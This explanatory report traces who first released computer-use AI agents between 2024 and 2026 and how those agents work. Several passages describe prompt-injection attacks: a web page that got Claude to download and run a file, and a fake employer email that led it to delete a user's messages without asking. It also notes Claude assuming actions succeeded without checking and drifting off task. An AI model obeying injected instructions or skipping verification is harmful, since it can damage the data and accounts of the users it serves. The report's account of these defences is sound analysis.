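# Who released computer-use agents first, October 2024 to 2025

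## Computer-use agents and the ways of releasing them

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as filling in a form or ordering groceries, by operating software through the same on-screen interface people use. It reads the screen, then clicks, types and scrolls on a desktop computer, in a web browser or on a phone. Between October 2024 and October 2025, five companies released such agents: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the United States, and ByteDance and Zhipu in China. Some opened theirs to any programmer with an account, others to paying subscribers or to testers they chose. Which company came first therefore depends on what counts as a computer-use agent and what counts as a release.

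A graphical user interface, or GUI, consists of buttons, menus, windows and text fields. Researchers often write "GUI agent" where the companies write "computer use". *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) defines these agents as ones that work inside a GUI and use a large language model to plan and generate their actions. A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text. The models in these systems usually accept images as well, but they still output text.

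### The loop

A model that outputs only text cannot press a button, so an ordinary program has to send it pictures of the screen and pass its commands to the computer. *Computer use*, Anthropic's guide for programmers working with its Claude models, illustrates this with the task "Save a picture of a cat to my desktop."

The program sends the model that sentence and a list of the actions it may request, such as taking a screenshot, clicking at a point or typing. The model has no picture of the desktop yet, so it asks for a screenshot. The program captures the screen and sends the image back. OpenAI's models also often begin by asking for a screenshot, according to the company's guide *Computer use*.

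The model now has to choose an action. It needs a browser to find a picture, and the screenshot shows a browser icon. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a 2026 version of the same guide, the model responds with a left click at (512, 742), which means 512 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 742 from the top. Turning a description such as "the browser icon" into an exact place on the screen is called grounding, and it is a common point of failure. Anthropic warns that Claude may get coordinates wrong. The program around the model can also introduce errors. If it shrinks the screenshot to half size before sending it, it has to double the coordinates before it clicks, or the pointer lands in the wrong place.

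The program carries out the click, normally on a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one), and takes another screenshot. If the browser has opened, the model can click on the address bar, type "pictures of cats", find an image in the results and save it. Anthropic calls this repetition the "agent loop". In the 2026 version, the model often returns several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The program runs them in order and skips the rest if one fails, since text typed after a missed click may go into the wrong field.

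Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action worked without checking, so Anthropic advises programmers to tell it explicitly to take a new screenshot after each step and judge whether the step succeeded.

The loop ends when the model replies with text and requests no further action. Anthropic's sample program also stops the loop after ten rounds so that a stuck agent does not run up a bill. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks companies use to compare agents, have a similar limit called a step budget, which is the number of actions an agent may take before the test stops.

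An agent may also stop to ask the user a question. Anthropic says programmers should refer some decisions to a human, such as accepting cookies, making financial transactions and agreeing to terms of service. In OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the model itself asks for help with login details and with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out.

OpenAI's and Google's agents run essentially the same loop as Anthropic's. OpenAI's model reasons in writing about the current and past screenshots before each action. Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) describes a model that receives the user's request, a screenshot and a history of recent actions. The model can ask the user to confirm an action, and Google requires confirmation for purchases and some other actions. Google's loop can end in success, an error, a safety refusal or a decision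 by the user.

Everything on the screen goes into the model's input, including text that strangers wrote. A web page can carry instructions aimed at the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude will sometimes follow such instructions even when they conflict with the user's. It therefore advises running the agent on a virtual machine with few privileges and keeping sensitive data away from it. One of the main practical differences between the forms of release is who provides that machine.

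### What the agent sees and where it acts

The cat example assumes that the agent sees a screenshot. Screenshots are the most general kind of input, because every program with a GUI produces a picture, but also the most demanding, because the agent has to identify and locate buttons from pixels alone. A screenshot-only agent sees nothing but that image. OpenAI describes its model this way, saying that it processes raw pixels and acts with a virtual mouse and keyboard.

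In a browser, an agent may also read the page's code. The code labels the Submit button and identifies it as a button, so the agent can find it by its label and has much less grounding to do. But page code covers only web pages, and it may reveal little about things that a page draws as a picture, such as a chart. Google's Project Mariner, a browser agent, combined both kinds of input. *Introducing Gemini 2.0* (Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu, 2024) lists the pixels on the screen alongside "web elements like text, code, images and forms".

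Agents can also use the accessibility data that operating systems and browsers provide to screen readers, the programs that read interfaces aloud to blind people. This data typically lists the role, label and position of each element on the screen. It covers desktop programs and phone apps as well as browsers, but its quality depends on how carefully each program's developers labelled their buttons.

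Some systems do not fit either category exactly. Google's Gemini 2.5 model receives the current web address with each new screenshot, so strictly speaking it is not screenshot-only. The difference matters little, because a person could usually read the same address at the top of the browser window.

*How Smart Is Your GUI Agent?* (Feng and Chen, 2026) distinguishes agents that act on the web, the desktop and the phone. Desktop control is the broadest, since the agent can move between programs, including a browser, and handle files. A browser agent is easier to set up because it doesn't need a full desktop environment, but it works only inside web pages and cannot rename a file or open a spreadsheet program on the user's machine. A phone agent taps and swipes instead of using a mouse, and it works through apps, many of which have no equivalent web page.

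A product's name does not reliably show which of these settings it covers. Google DeepMind named its 2025 model "Computer Use" but said in the same post that it was mainly for browsers, showed promise on phones and was not yet optimised for controlling a desktop operating system. A definition limited to control of a whole desktop would also exclude Project Mariner, which could type, scroll and click only in the browser's active tab. The broader definition, which covers all three settings, matches how the companies and researchers use the term.

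### Scripts and API calls

Software that clicks buttons on a user's behalf is much older than these agents. Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, dates from 2004, and testers use it to repeat the same sequence of clicks. A programmer writes the script's steps in advance, such as finding the element with a certain identifier and clicking it. If the website's owner moves or renames that element, the script may break, and Zhang and colleagues note that such tools needed frequent manual updates for this reason. A computer-use agent instead gets only the goal and picks each step after looking at the screen.

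The border between agents and older automation is less sharp than that suggests. Feng and Chen sort GUI automation into six levels, from 0, where the user does everything, to 5, where the agent can run any software unaided. They put Selenium at level 2 because it performs single steps on explicit instruction. They cite Claude's computer use as an example of level 4, where an agent handles a task across several applications and rarely needs help, but they also call it only "a promising step toward" that level. Level 3, which they describe as the start of true GUI agents, includes both commercial platforms that follow conditional rules and agents that run on language models. Zhang and colleagues would exclude the rule-based platforms. Their stricter test is more useful for dating releases, since companies had been selling rule-based tools for many years before 2024.

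A model can also act without a screen by calling software through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another. One of Anthropic's examples pairs computer use with a weather tool. The model outputs the tool's name and a location, such as "San Francisco, CA", and receives the forecast as data. Calling an API is generally faster and more dependable than operating a website, but it works only where somebody has built an API and granted access to it. Zhang and colleagues' main argument for GUI agents is that most software has a screen, while much of it has no API that an outsider can call.

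This distinction is less clear in practice for two reasons. Programmers usually connect to a computer-use model through an API, so "API" in a launch announcement may describe how customers reach the model, not how the model acts. A single system can also act both ways. For example, Anthropic's sample request for the cat task includes a tool for typed system commands, which a model could in principle use to fetch the picture without clicking anything. Such a system is still a computer-use agent as long as it can operate the screen when it needs to.

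### Forms of release

An announcement describes or demonstrates a system that nobody outside the company can use yet. One post can be a release for some people and an announcement for others. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) released a browser agent to certain subscribers, but only announced to programmers that the underlying model would be available through the API "soon".

In an invited trial, the company selects or approves each user. Google calls these people "trusted testers". In *Google reveals new AI capabilities*, a Semafor report on a visit to Google's headquarters, Albergotti (2024) wrote that the company demonstrated Project Mariner and other tools, but that only trusted testers could use them. Mariner's testers installed an experimental extension in the Chrome browser. Other trials take applications. Futu News reported that Zhipu had invited people to apply for internal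 testing of its AutoGLM agent on Android phones. In both cases, users supply the device and wait for the company's approval.

A developer beta is an unfinished capability that any programmer with an account can call through an API, without waiting for an invitation. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced one, available through the company's own API and the cloud services of Amazon and Google. Anthropic hosted no machine for the model to operate. Willison's *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024) explained on launch day, "You provide the computer." The programmer needs a virtual machine or something similar, code that turns the model's requests into real clicks, and the loop that connects the two, and also pays to use the model. Anthropic published a working example to start from. People who cannot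 program can use a developer beta only through products that others build on it. Companies use different labels for this kind of release. Google's "public preview" of the Gemini 2.5 model, open to developers through its API, is a developer beta in this sense.

A public browser plugin requires far less of the user. Anyone who can install an extension can use the agent, and it works in the user's own browser, where they may already be logged in to email or a shop. Futu News described AutoGLM's browser version as available this way. A plugin is public if the company does not vet the people who install it. Mariner was also a browser extension, but it was not public in this sense.

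In a research preview, a company opens an unfinished product to a defined group of customers, such as one subscription tier. OpenAI at first limited Operator to US subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan (Willison, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). Users gave Operator a task, which it carried out in a browser on OpenAI's machines, and they stepped in only occasionally, for instance to enter a password or payment details. A research preview requires the least technical skill of these forms of release, but even a skilled programmer could not use Operator without meeting the location and subscription requirements.

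Open weights are a trained model's parameters, the numbers set by training, published so that others can download and run the model. The download page for ByteDance's *UI-TARS-7B-DPO* lists four large files totalling about 16.6 gigabytes, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. In practice, users need a computer with a powerful graphics processor, either their own or rented in the cloud. They also need a program to take the screenshots and perform the clicks, and ByteDance published one, *UI-TARS-desktop* (2025). Once users have downloaded the files, they can keep running the model without the company's continuing permission, whereas a company can end access to a beta or preview.

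These forms of release can't be ranked on a single scale from closed to open. A developer beta is open to more people than a research preview limited to one country, but it requires much more work from each user. Anyone is allowed to use open weights, but the hardware needed to run them is too expensive for many people.

The six headline dates are:

- 22 October 2024: Anthropic
- 25 October 2024: Zhipu
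- 11 December 2024: Google (Project Mariner)
- 21 January 2025: ByteDance
- 23 January 2025: OpenAI
- 7 October 2025: Google (Gemini 2.5 Computer Use)

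## Anthropic's computer-use beta for developers

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model and a beta of a new capability it called computer use. Anyone could chat with the upgraded model that day, but only programmers could try computer use, through Anthropic's API or the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Amazon (2024) confirmed that the beta opened on Bedrock the same day. Anthropic promoted Claude as the first frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to offer computer use in public beta, but warned that the capability was "at times cumbersome and error-prone".

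The main change was in the model's ability to give the coordinates of an item in a screenshot. Earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not do this reliably, as Willison noted on launch day, so a program could not use their answers to click. Google's Gemini models could already return boxes around objects in an image. According to *Developing a computer use model*, a post Anthropic published with the launch, the company trained Claude to count how many pixels the cursor had to move to reach its target. Anthropic used only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and kept the model off the internet during training. Its researchers were surprised at how quickly the skill carried over to other software.

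### What the developer had to supply

Developers had to supply the computer and the loop that ran the agent, but Anthropic published a demonstration on launch day that made both easy to set up. Willison started it with a single command. It created a Linux desktop in an isolated container on Willison's Mac and provided a web page with a chat panel next to a live view of the desktop. Willison asked the agent to go to a website and search for pelicans, which worked the first time. The agent also compiled a small program and installed missing video software, but it failed to solve a Sudoku puzzle.

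Anthropic's written instructions to the model suggest where earlier attempts had gone wrong. Anthropic told the model to consult a screenshot before moving the cursor, to click buttons in the centre rather than on the edge, and to take another screenshot if a program did not open at once, since some start slowly. It also advised developers not to send screenshots larger than about 1,280 by 800 pixels, to avoid resizing problems.

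Developers turned on the beta by adding a line to each request. Anthropic charged for it by the token (a short piece of text), as it did for any other use of the model. The mouse-and-keyboard tool and its standing instructions added 1,149 tokens to every request, not counting screenshots. Anthropic's sample loop also sent the whole conversation again in each round, so requests became longer and more expensive as a task went on. Developers who built the capability into their products were supposed to explain the risks to users and get their consent.

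### Filling in a form

Anthropic's announcement gives the example request "use data from my computer and online to fill out this form". The model would break this down into checking a spreadsheet, opening a browser, finding the relevant web pages and entering the data. The *Model Card Addendum*, Anthropic's technical document for the release, shows a similar but more detailed task.

In that task, the user has three browser tabs open: a spreadsheet of vendors, a vendor request form and a portal for looking up vendors. The user asks Claude to complete the form for one company at a time and to search the portal for anything the spreadsheet lacks. Claude also has to check that each form has gone through before starting the next.

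Claude sees the spreadsheet first. To find out what the form requires, it has to request a click on the second tab. The developer's program performs the click and returns a screenshot of the form, from which Claude reads the field names. The spreadsheet contains no email addresses, so Claude goes to the third tab, searches for the first vendor on the list and finds the missing details. It then returns to the form, fills in one field at a time and submits it. It needs one more screenshot to confirm that the submission worked.

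A programmer writing a script would have had to plan for the missing email addresses, whereas Claude worked out from the screen that it needed the portal. But Claude's approach takes many steps. If each field takes a click and some typing, a form with ten fields takes about twenty actions per company, and one misplaced click can put the right data in the wrong box.

### Early users and known weaknesses

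Anthropic named six companies that had already begun to try computer use: Asana, Canva, Cognition, DoorDash, Replit and The Browser Company. Their tasks took dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps. Anthropic gave details only about Replit, which was developing a feature that evaluates apps while its coding agent is still building them. Anthropic did not report how often the companies' tasks succeeded. In its own test on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software, the model completed only 14.9%.

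The announcement recommends starting with low-risk tasks and says that scrolling, dragging and zooming, which people find effortless, "present challenges" for Claude. The companion post goes further, listing dragging and zooming among the actions that Claude "can't yet attempt". Claude saw the screen as a series of still images, which Anthropic compared to a flipbook, so it could also miss a notification that appeared and vanished between two screenshots.

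While Anthropic was recording its launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. In another session, it left a coding task and started looking at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

The developer guide adds that Claude could be too slow for work where a person is waiting, and that it had trouble with drop-down menus. Anthropic suggested using keyboard shortcuts for those menus. A later model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came with dedicated scrolling commands and finer control of the mouse button, which made it easier to select spreadsheet cells.

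### Safeguards and outside testing

Anthropic thought it better to release computer use while it was still unreliable, and find the safety problems early, than to add it for the first time to a far more dangerous model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels by how much catastrophic harm they could enable, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. The company judged that the upgraded model remained at level 2, because computer use mostly made it easier to apply skills the model already had.

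Anthropic expected more ordinary problems, such as spam, misinformation and fraud. Its red-teamers, who deliberately try to misuse a system, identified four specific risks: creating accounts in bulk, distributing content in bulk, getting around age checks and filling in forms abusively. Anthropic did not consider any of these risks imminent. It built classifiers, programs that sort activity into categories, to detect when a customer was using the capability and whether harm was occurring. The US presidential election was two weeks away, so the company also monitored election-related requests. It steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and interacting with government websites.

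Prompt injection was harder to prevent. Anthropic had trained the model to resist malicious instructions, but the security researcher Johann Rehberger soon defeated this training with a web page, as Willison noted in an update to his launch-day post. The page simply asked the "computer" to download and launch a file called Support Tool. Anthropic's main protection was therefore the isolated machine it told developers to use, but it could not make them use one.

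The US and UK AI Safety Institutes also tested the upgraded model before its release. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covered biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards against misuse, but not the model's control of a screen. When the institutes ran the model as an agent, they gave it text-based tools such as a command line and a Python interpreter.

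UK AISI found that the model solved 36% of the institute's apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, while the best comparison model solved 29%. US AISI and UK AISI could usually get around the safeguards they tested. In their technical report, they warned against using the results to judge whether the model was safe to release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). One passage of the report gives the release date as 10 October, apparently by mistake, since the introduction and the model's identifier both give 22 October.

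Almost all the public evidence on the safety of screen control at launch came from Anthropic, which said that its red-teaming had included independent testers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out a separate assessment.

### An agent, or a part for building one?

A developer who only sent Claude a request would get back a command to take a screenshot or click at a certain point, but nothing would happen on screen. By this reasoning, Anthropic released a component, and the agent is whatever the developer builds with it. The AI Agent Index, a database hosted at MIT, partly supports this view in its entry *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*. Under reasoning, planning and memory, the entry's only remark is that "it's an LLM and doesn't include scaffolding", which is the code around a model that lets it act.

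But the same database lists the model among its agents, with a deployment date of 22 October 2024. That is also reasonable, because Claude, unlike a script, chose each step from what was on the screen. The surrounding program only took screenshots and carried out Claude's instructions. Anthropic published such a program on launch day, and Willison got it working without writing any code.

The second answer is stronger if it refers to the whole package. The model could not carry out a task by itself, but it could when combined with the demonstration, and any developer with an account could run both on 22 October. The package was still far from a consumer product. Users needed an API key and had to be comfortable with a command line, and the demonstration operated a fresh Linux desktop without their files or logged-in accounts.

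If only finished products count, Anthropic's October beta doesn't qualify, and its consumer versions came after OpenAI's Operator. Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model doesn't qualify either, because developers also had to connect it to a browser or device through their own code.

### Versions for people who do not program

Anthropic's first computer-use product for non-programmers was an extension for the Chrome browser, which it began testing ten months after the developer beta. Control of the whole desktop took another seven months. Anthropic's *Release notes* for its consumer apps date the main steps:

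| Date | What became available | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | Chrome extension | A pilot group of 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan |
| 16 September 2025 | Chrome extension | 10,000 Max subscribers |
| 29 September 2025 | Chrome extension | Remaining Max subscribers on the waitlist |
| 24 November 2025 | Chrome extension | All Max subscribers |
| 18 December 2025 | Chrome extension | Subscribers to any paid plan |
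| 23 March 2026 | Control of the user's own desktop | Pro and Max subscribers |

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* gives the size of the pilot and describes the pilot as a research preview. It was closer to an invited trial, because Anthropic admitted people from a waitlist and asked for "trusted testers". The extension became a research preview in the stricter sense on 24 November 2025, when every Max subscriber could install it without waiting for approval.

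Anthropic moved slowly because of prompt injection. The extension worked in the user's own browser, where a successful attack could reach their email and accounts. In tests with 123 attacks, 23.6% succeeded before the company added new safeguards. In one of these, an email that claimed to come from the user's employer asked Claude to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude did so without asking the user. The new safeguards stopped that attack and cut the overall rate to 11.2%, lower than the rate for the older computer-use capability. Anthropic also blocked financial, adult and piracy sites, and had Claude ask the user before publishing, buying or sharing personal data.

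The extension covered only the browser. The first consumer product to match the 2024 beta's scope came on 23 March 2026, when Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) introduced a research preview inside two existing tools, Claude Cowork and Claude Code. Users enabled it in the settings of the Claude desktop app and needed no other setup. Windows users got access on 3 April, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026).

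In this version, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude first looks for a direct connection to the service it needs, such as Gmail or Slack, then tries a browser. It clicks through desktop programs only as a last resort, which is slower and more error-prone. Claude works directly in the user's programs, without the isolated machine that Anthropic had urged developers to use in 2024. Instead, Claude asks for permission before it uses each app, and Anthropic blocks some apps by default, including those for investment and cryptocurrency trading.

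Anthropic made the Chrome extension generally available on every paid plan in August 2026. By then its defences had improved a great deal. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports a newer test with stronger attacks, in which none succeeded against Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5 with all safeguards on. These are Anthropic's own tests. The attacks differ from those of 2025, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

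The developer version left beta on Anthropic's API on 19 August 2026, almost 22 months after its launch, and on Google Cloud a day later, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Anthropic still lists it as a beta on Amazon Bedrock, while AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes the current tools as generally available there on newer Claude models. A companion tool for browsers now reads the structure of a web page as well as the screenshot. In Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use*, a healthcare and insurance customer reported that its longest claims task had dropped from 32 minutes to 13 with the updated computer-use tool.

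Developers still supply the machine and carry out each action themselves. Desktop control for consumers remained in beta in November 2026, and Anthropic did not yet offer it on its Team and Enterprise plans.

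## Zhipu's AutoGLM: a browser plugin and an invited phone trial

On 25 October 2024, three days after Anthropic's launch, the Chinese company Zhipu released two computer-use agents, both called AutoGLM. One was a browser plugin that anyone could install. The other operated an Android phone and was available only to invited testers. Early press reports focused on the phone agent, so the browser version is easy to overlook.

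Zhipu grew out of a computer science laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. It develops the GLM family of language models and a chatbot called Qingyan, and now uses the name Z.ai outside China.

The browser agent was part of the Qingyan plugin, which users could download from the Chrome and Edge extension stores. *AutoGLM* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024), the technical paper for the release, says the plugin offered "select" web capabilities but does not list them. The project page has recordings of the agent reserving a restaurant table on OpenTable, creating an issue on the programming site GitLab, and finding the most popular guides to Rome on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. The recordings show the full system, so the public plugin may have done less.

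People applied for the phone agent through an online form and waited for an invitation. Testers spoke or typed a command, and the agent opened the right app and carried it out. It worked with popular Chinese apps, including WeChat for messaging, Taobao for shopping and Meituan for food delivery. *China's Zhipu AI says its app can operate your smartphone for you*, a South China Morning Post report reprinted in The Star, noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its products in China. Most of Zhipu's intended users therefore had no official access to Claude's computer use.

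Unlike Anthropic's beta, both versions of AutoGLM were ready for consumers to use directly, but neither could operate a desktop computer.

### The date of the first release

Published accounts put AutoGLM's first release on 25 October, on 28 October or in November 2024. The best-supported date is 25 October, which Zhipu itself gives. Only days after Anthropic's launch, the Taiwanese technology site 電腦王阿達 reported that Zhipu had announced AutoGLM on that date along with a new voice model, GLM-4-Voice. The site added that people who had signed up were already using the phone agent and sharing videos of it.

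The later October date comes from the project page, where Liu and colleagues label their original videos "Initial Release 2024.10.28". The AI Agent Index's *AutoGLM* entry gives the same date but links to that page for the initial release, so it is probably not independent evidence. The index's dates for later versions of AutoGLM also differ from press reports, in one case by three weeks.

The most likely explanation for the two dates is that Zhipu launched AutoGLM on Friday, 25 October, and the researchers put up their project page after the weekend. The South China Morning Post's reporter tested the phone app on Monday, 28 October, and by the time the article appeared, test users were already complaining in a WeChat group about how slow it was.

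Zhipu unveiled AutoGLM before November. At an event that month, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, announced an upgraded version, according to *Zhipu delivers the latest results of AI Agent*, a report on the event by the Wallstreetcn journalist Liu (2024). *Zhipu Unveils AI Agent Apps* (Zhang, 2025) mistakenly, though understandably, says that Zhipu unveiled AutoGLM there.

In one demonstration, the browser agent books a table for 23 October 2024, so Zhipu presumably had the agent working by then.

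### A planner and a grounder

Anthropic had trained a single model, Claude, to choose an action and work out its coordinates. Zhipu split this work between two models, a planner that chooses the next action and describes the item to act on, and a grounder that finds that item on the screen.

In Liu and colleagues' example, an agent has to press a Submit button on Reddit. An ordinary agent outputs a click at (823, 684). AutoGLM's planner instead outputs a click on "the 'Submit' button on the bottom right". The grounder converts that description to the coordinates (823, 684), and the program clicks there.

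Zhipu made the split because existing models were better at planning actions than at locating their targets on the screen. According to Liu and colleagues, most errors on existing benchmarks came from picking the wrong element. For example, a model might correctly decide to submit a form but click beside the button.

The two skills also need different training data. Examples for a grounder are easy to collect because a program can do it automatically, for example by opening thousands of web pages and recording the label and position of every button. Examples of good planning are much harder to get, since somebody has to carry out a whole task.

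Liu and colleagues tested the split on VAB-WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks. They ran each of three versions of OpenAI's models first on its own and then as a planner with Zhipu's grounder.

| Planner | Tasks completed alone | Tasks completed with Zhipu's grounder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading text | 14.3% | 18.1% |
| GPT-4o, seeing images | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4 vision preview, seeing images | 18.8% | 36.4% |

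The planners were the same in both runs, so the improvement came from no longer having them find the coordinates. It was largest for the models that worked from images, as one would expect if the main difficulty was locating things in a picture. GPT-4o gained only 3.8 percentage points when it read the page as text.

But even the best combination failed at almost two thirds of the tasks. A grounder can't correct the error when the planner chooses the wrong button, and it may have trouble with a vague description, such as "the Submit button" on a page that has two.

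### Practising on failed tasks

A common way to train a planner is behaviour cloning, which uses recordings of experts completing tasks. Liu and colleagues write that these recordings are expensive and that the experts usually make no mistakes, so the model gets no examples of recovering from one. An agent on a real website often needs to recover, for example when it opens the wrong menu or an advertisement covers the page.

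Liu and colleagues first used about 1,000 recordings to bring GLM-4-9B, a fairly small model with nine billion parameters, to a 22.4% success rate on the web benchmark. By then they had used up their recordings and task instructions.

They then turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the actions that led to success more likely. It needs a large supply of tasks, so the researchers had the system write new ones from the tasks it had failed:

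1. The agent attempts a set of tasks.
2. The system takes the instructions for the failed tasks and rewrites them, making some simpler and others more complicated.
3. A critic, a second model that estimates how well the agent is likely to do, filters the new instructions.
4. The agent attempts the remaining tasks in the next phase of training, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest chair with at least four stars in an online shop, and the agent fails. A simpler version of the task might only ask it to sort the chairs by price. Once the agent can do that, it has a better chance with the original request. The tasks can therefore get harder as the agent improves, without anyone having to write them in advance.

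Because the tasks keep changing, a model that trains only on the newest batch may lose abilities it had before. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues limited how much each update could change the model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new versions give to each action. They also retrained the model on some of its earlier experience, selected according to the model's confidence in the actions in it. Without these measures, the model did not improve consistently from one round to the next.

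The finished AutoGLM, which Zhipu had also trained in the benchmark's environment, completed 55.2% of the same tasks. Liu and colleagues explain the training cycle mainly through this web example and give far less detail about training the phone agent.

### The accessibility service

Android normally keeps apps apart, so a food delivery app cannot press buttons in a messaging app. To let their agent work across apps, Liu and colleagues used Android's AccessibilityService, which lets an app, with the user's permission, tap and swipe in other apps and read the accessibility data that screen readers rely on.

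If AutoGLM read that data, it was not screenshot-only. Liu and colleagues do not specify whether it did.

There is some evidence that the 2024 phone agent worked from screenshots alone, but not enough to say that it did. A grounder that turns descriptions into coordinates is most useful to an agent that works from images, and Liu and colleagues emphasise the need for high-resolution pictures. But they also write that graphical interfaces offer agents "rich textual and visual inputs".

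The service also let AutoGLM operate testers' personal phones, without the isolation that Anthropic recommended for Claude. These phones held the testers' messages and shopping accounts, so the agent's mistakes had immediate consequences.

### What happened when a reporter tried it

A South China Morning Post reporter asked the phone agent to order a latte. The agent opened Meituan, searched for cafes, ranked them by distance, chose the nearest and selected the correct drink. It then asked the reporter to confirm before it paid.

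Other requests went badly, according to the article in The Star. The agent sent WeChat messages to the wrong recipient. It booked a hotel room for 30 days when the reporter had asked for two. It summarized a web page when asked to write a review of it.

Some of these errors may have begun with the voice input. Zhipu admitted in its manual for early users that speech recognition "still has lots of issues that need to be fixed". The agent could press every button correctly and still message the wrong person if speech recognition got the name wrong. Testers' other main complaint was that the agent was slow. One wrote that it would be faster to do the task yourself unless you were too busy.

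The payment check let users catch an expensive mistake, such as a wrong hotel booking, if they read the screen before approving it. It did not apply to WeChat messages, which involve no payment but are hard to take back once read.

The agent could also ask the user questions during a task. In one of the early videos that 電腦王阿達 described, a user asked for an Americano, and the agent asked which of two nearby shops to order from and whether the user wanted it plain or flavoured.

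Zhipu's own evaluators, who also used real phones, judged that AutoGLM completed 89.7% of common tasks in seven Chinese apps. The newspaper tried only a handful of requests, so its results don't disprove that figure, but they do show how a failure could affect someone using the agent on their own phone.

### GLM-PC and the November event

At its Agent OpenDay event on 29 November 2024, Zhipu presented an upgraded AutoGLM that could carry out tasks of more than 50 steps and move between apps within a single task. Users could save a short phrase to stand for a long instruction, or let the agent make minor choices for them. The browser version now covered dozens of websites.

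At the event AutoGLM also sent a digital red packet, a cash gift that people in China often send by phone. Zhipu stressed that the agent did this by operating the screen, without a script or an internal API. A single success in front of an audience, though striking, is weak evidence of reliability.

The new product that day was GLM-PC, Zhipu's first agent for desktop computers. It came just over five weeks after Anthropic's beta, and at first only people in Zhipu's internal test could use it. That made it an invited trial, like the phone app. The first phase of the test covered three kinds of work:

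- booking and attending online meetings for the user, then sending a summary
- downloading, sending and summarising documents
- searching the web and summarising the results.

Zhipu's offer was narrower than Anthropic's, which let developers use Claude to operate any program on the screen. According to the Wallstreetcn journalist Liu, Zhang Peng acknowledged at the time that large models were still some way from replacing people's office work.

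In December, Zhipu published the weights of CogAgent-9B, the model used in GLM-PC according to Zhipu AI's *CogAgent* (2024). Programmers could then download the model whether or not Zhipu had admitted them to the product trial.

Zhipu released an updated GLM-PC on 23 January 2025, the day OpenAI launched Operator. It described this version as open to the public, ending the invitation-only period after eight weeks.

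### AutoGLM 2.0 moves to the cloud

Zhipu launched its next agent for the general public, AutoGLM Rumination, on 31 March 2025. According to Reuters' *China's Zhipu AI launches free AI agent, intensifying domestic tech race*, the agent was free and could search the web, plan trips and write research reports. It combined AutoGLM's ability to operate websites with a model that reasons for longer before answering.

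On 20 August 2025, almost ten months after the first release, Zhipu took its phone agent out of the invited trial and launched AutoGLM 2.0 for iOS, Android and the web. Gong (2025) noted in *From Mobile Phones to AI Assistants* that the general public could now download the app. Zhipu's app had been operating phones since October 2024, but several reports called the new version the world's first mobile agent.

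The agent also no longer ran on the user's phone. It operated a virtual phone or computer on Zhipu's servers, while the user watched or did something else. In its draft prospectus for the Hong Kong stock exchange, Zhipu AI says this is more convenient because people can keep using their own devices while the agent works. The agent could also continue after the user went offline.

Safety was another reason. Zhipu did not want the agent acting recklessly on people's own phones or in their personal WeChat accounts. On a virtual phone, the company could record each action, and a user could step in.

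*China's Zhipu Unveils World's First Mobile Agent, Turning Phones Into AI Assistants* (Xu, 2025) describes a request to order 20 bubble teas from the nearest shop using a discount coupon. The agent gets past the advertisements, selects the drinks, checks the quantity and applies the coupon. The user only has to confirm the payment, as in the 2024 version.

The cloud phone starts without the user's accounts, so people have to log in to their shopping or social media apps on a machine that belongs to Zhipu. The AI Agent Index records that users can take control of the cloud computer to type a password, and that they have to approve payments and blog posts before the agent can submit them. They can also pause or stop the agent at any time.

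The index found little public information about what else protects them, and no documented technical guardrails, safety evaluations or outside testing. Zhipu may have done such work, but outsiders have no way to judge it. Anthropic, by contrast, had published its attack tests for the Chrome extension.

Zhipu also reported much better performance, including a score of 48.1 on the OSWorld desktop benchmark. It offered the agent to makers of other devices through an API, which the index lists as available on request, so access was more restricted than in a developer beta.

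### Open weights and the position in 2026

On 8 December 2025 Zhipu released Open-AutoGLM, a version that people could run themselves. It consists of a nine-billion-parameter model, AutoGLM-Phone-9B, and the code that connects the model to a phone. The licences allow commercial use and modification. TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology, reported that Open-AutoGLM could handle the main functions of more than 50 popular Chinese apps.

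Zhipu released the model partly for privacy reasons, saying it did not want to hold people's chats, payments and photo albums. A company or programmer who runs the model on their own hardware can keep that data from Zhipu, but anyone who runs it through a cloud service still has to trust the provider.

Open-AutoGLM also connects to the phone differently, through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a tool that lets programmers control a phone from a computer over a cable or Wi-Fi. The program reads the screen as an image, and the model chooses the next tap or swipe. Liu and colleagues show it finding a top-rated cinema on Google Maps and starting walking directions. They also show it liking three posts on X and then summarising them. It asks the user to confirm sensitive actions and hands over control for logins and CAPTCHAs.

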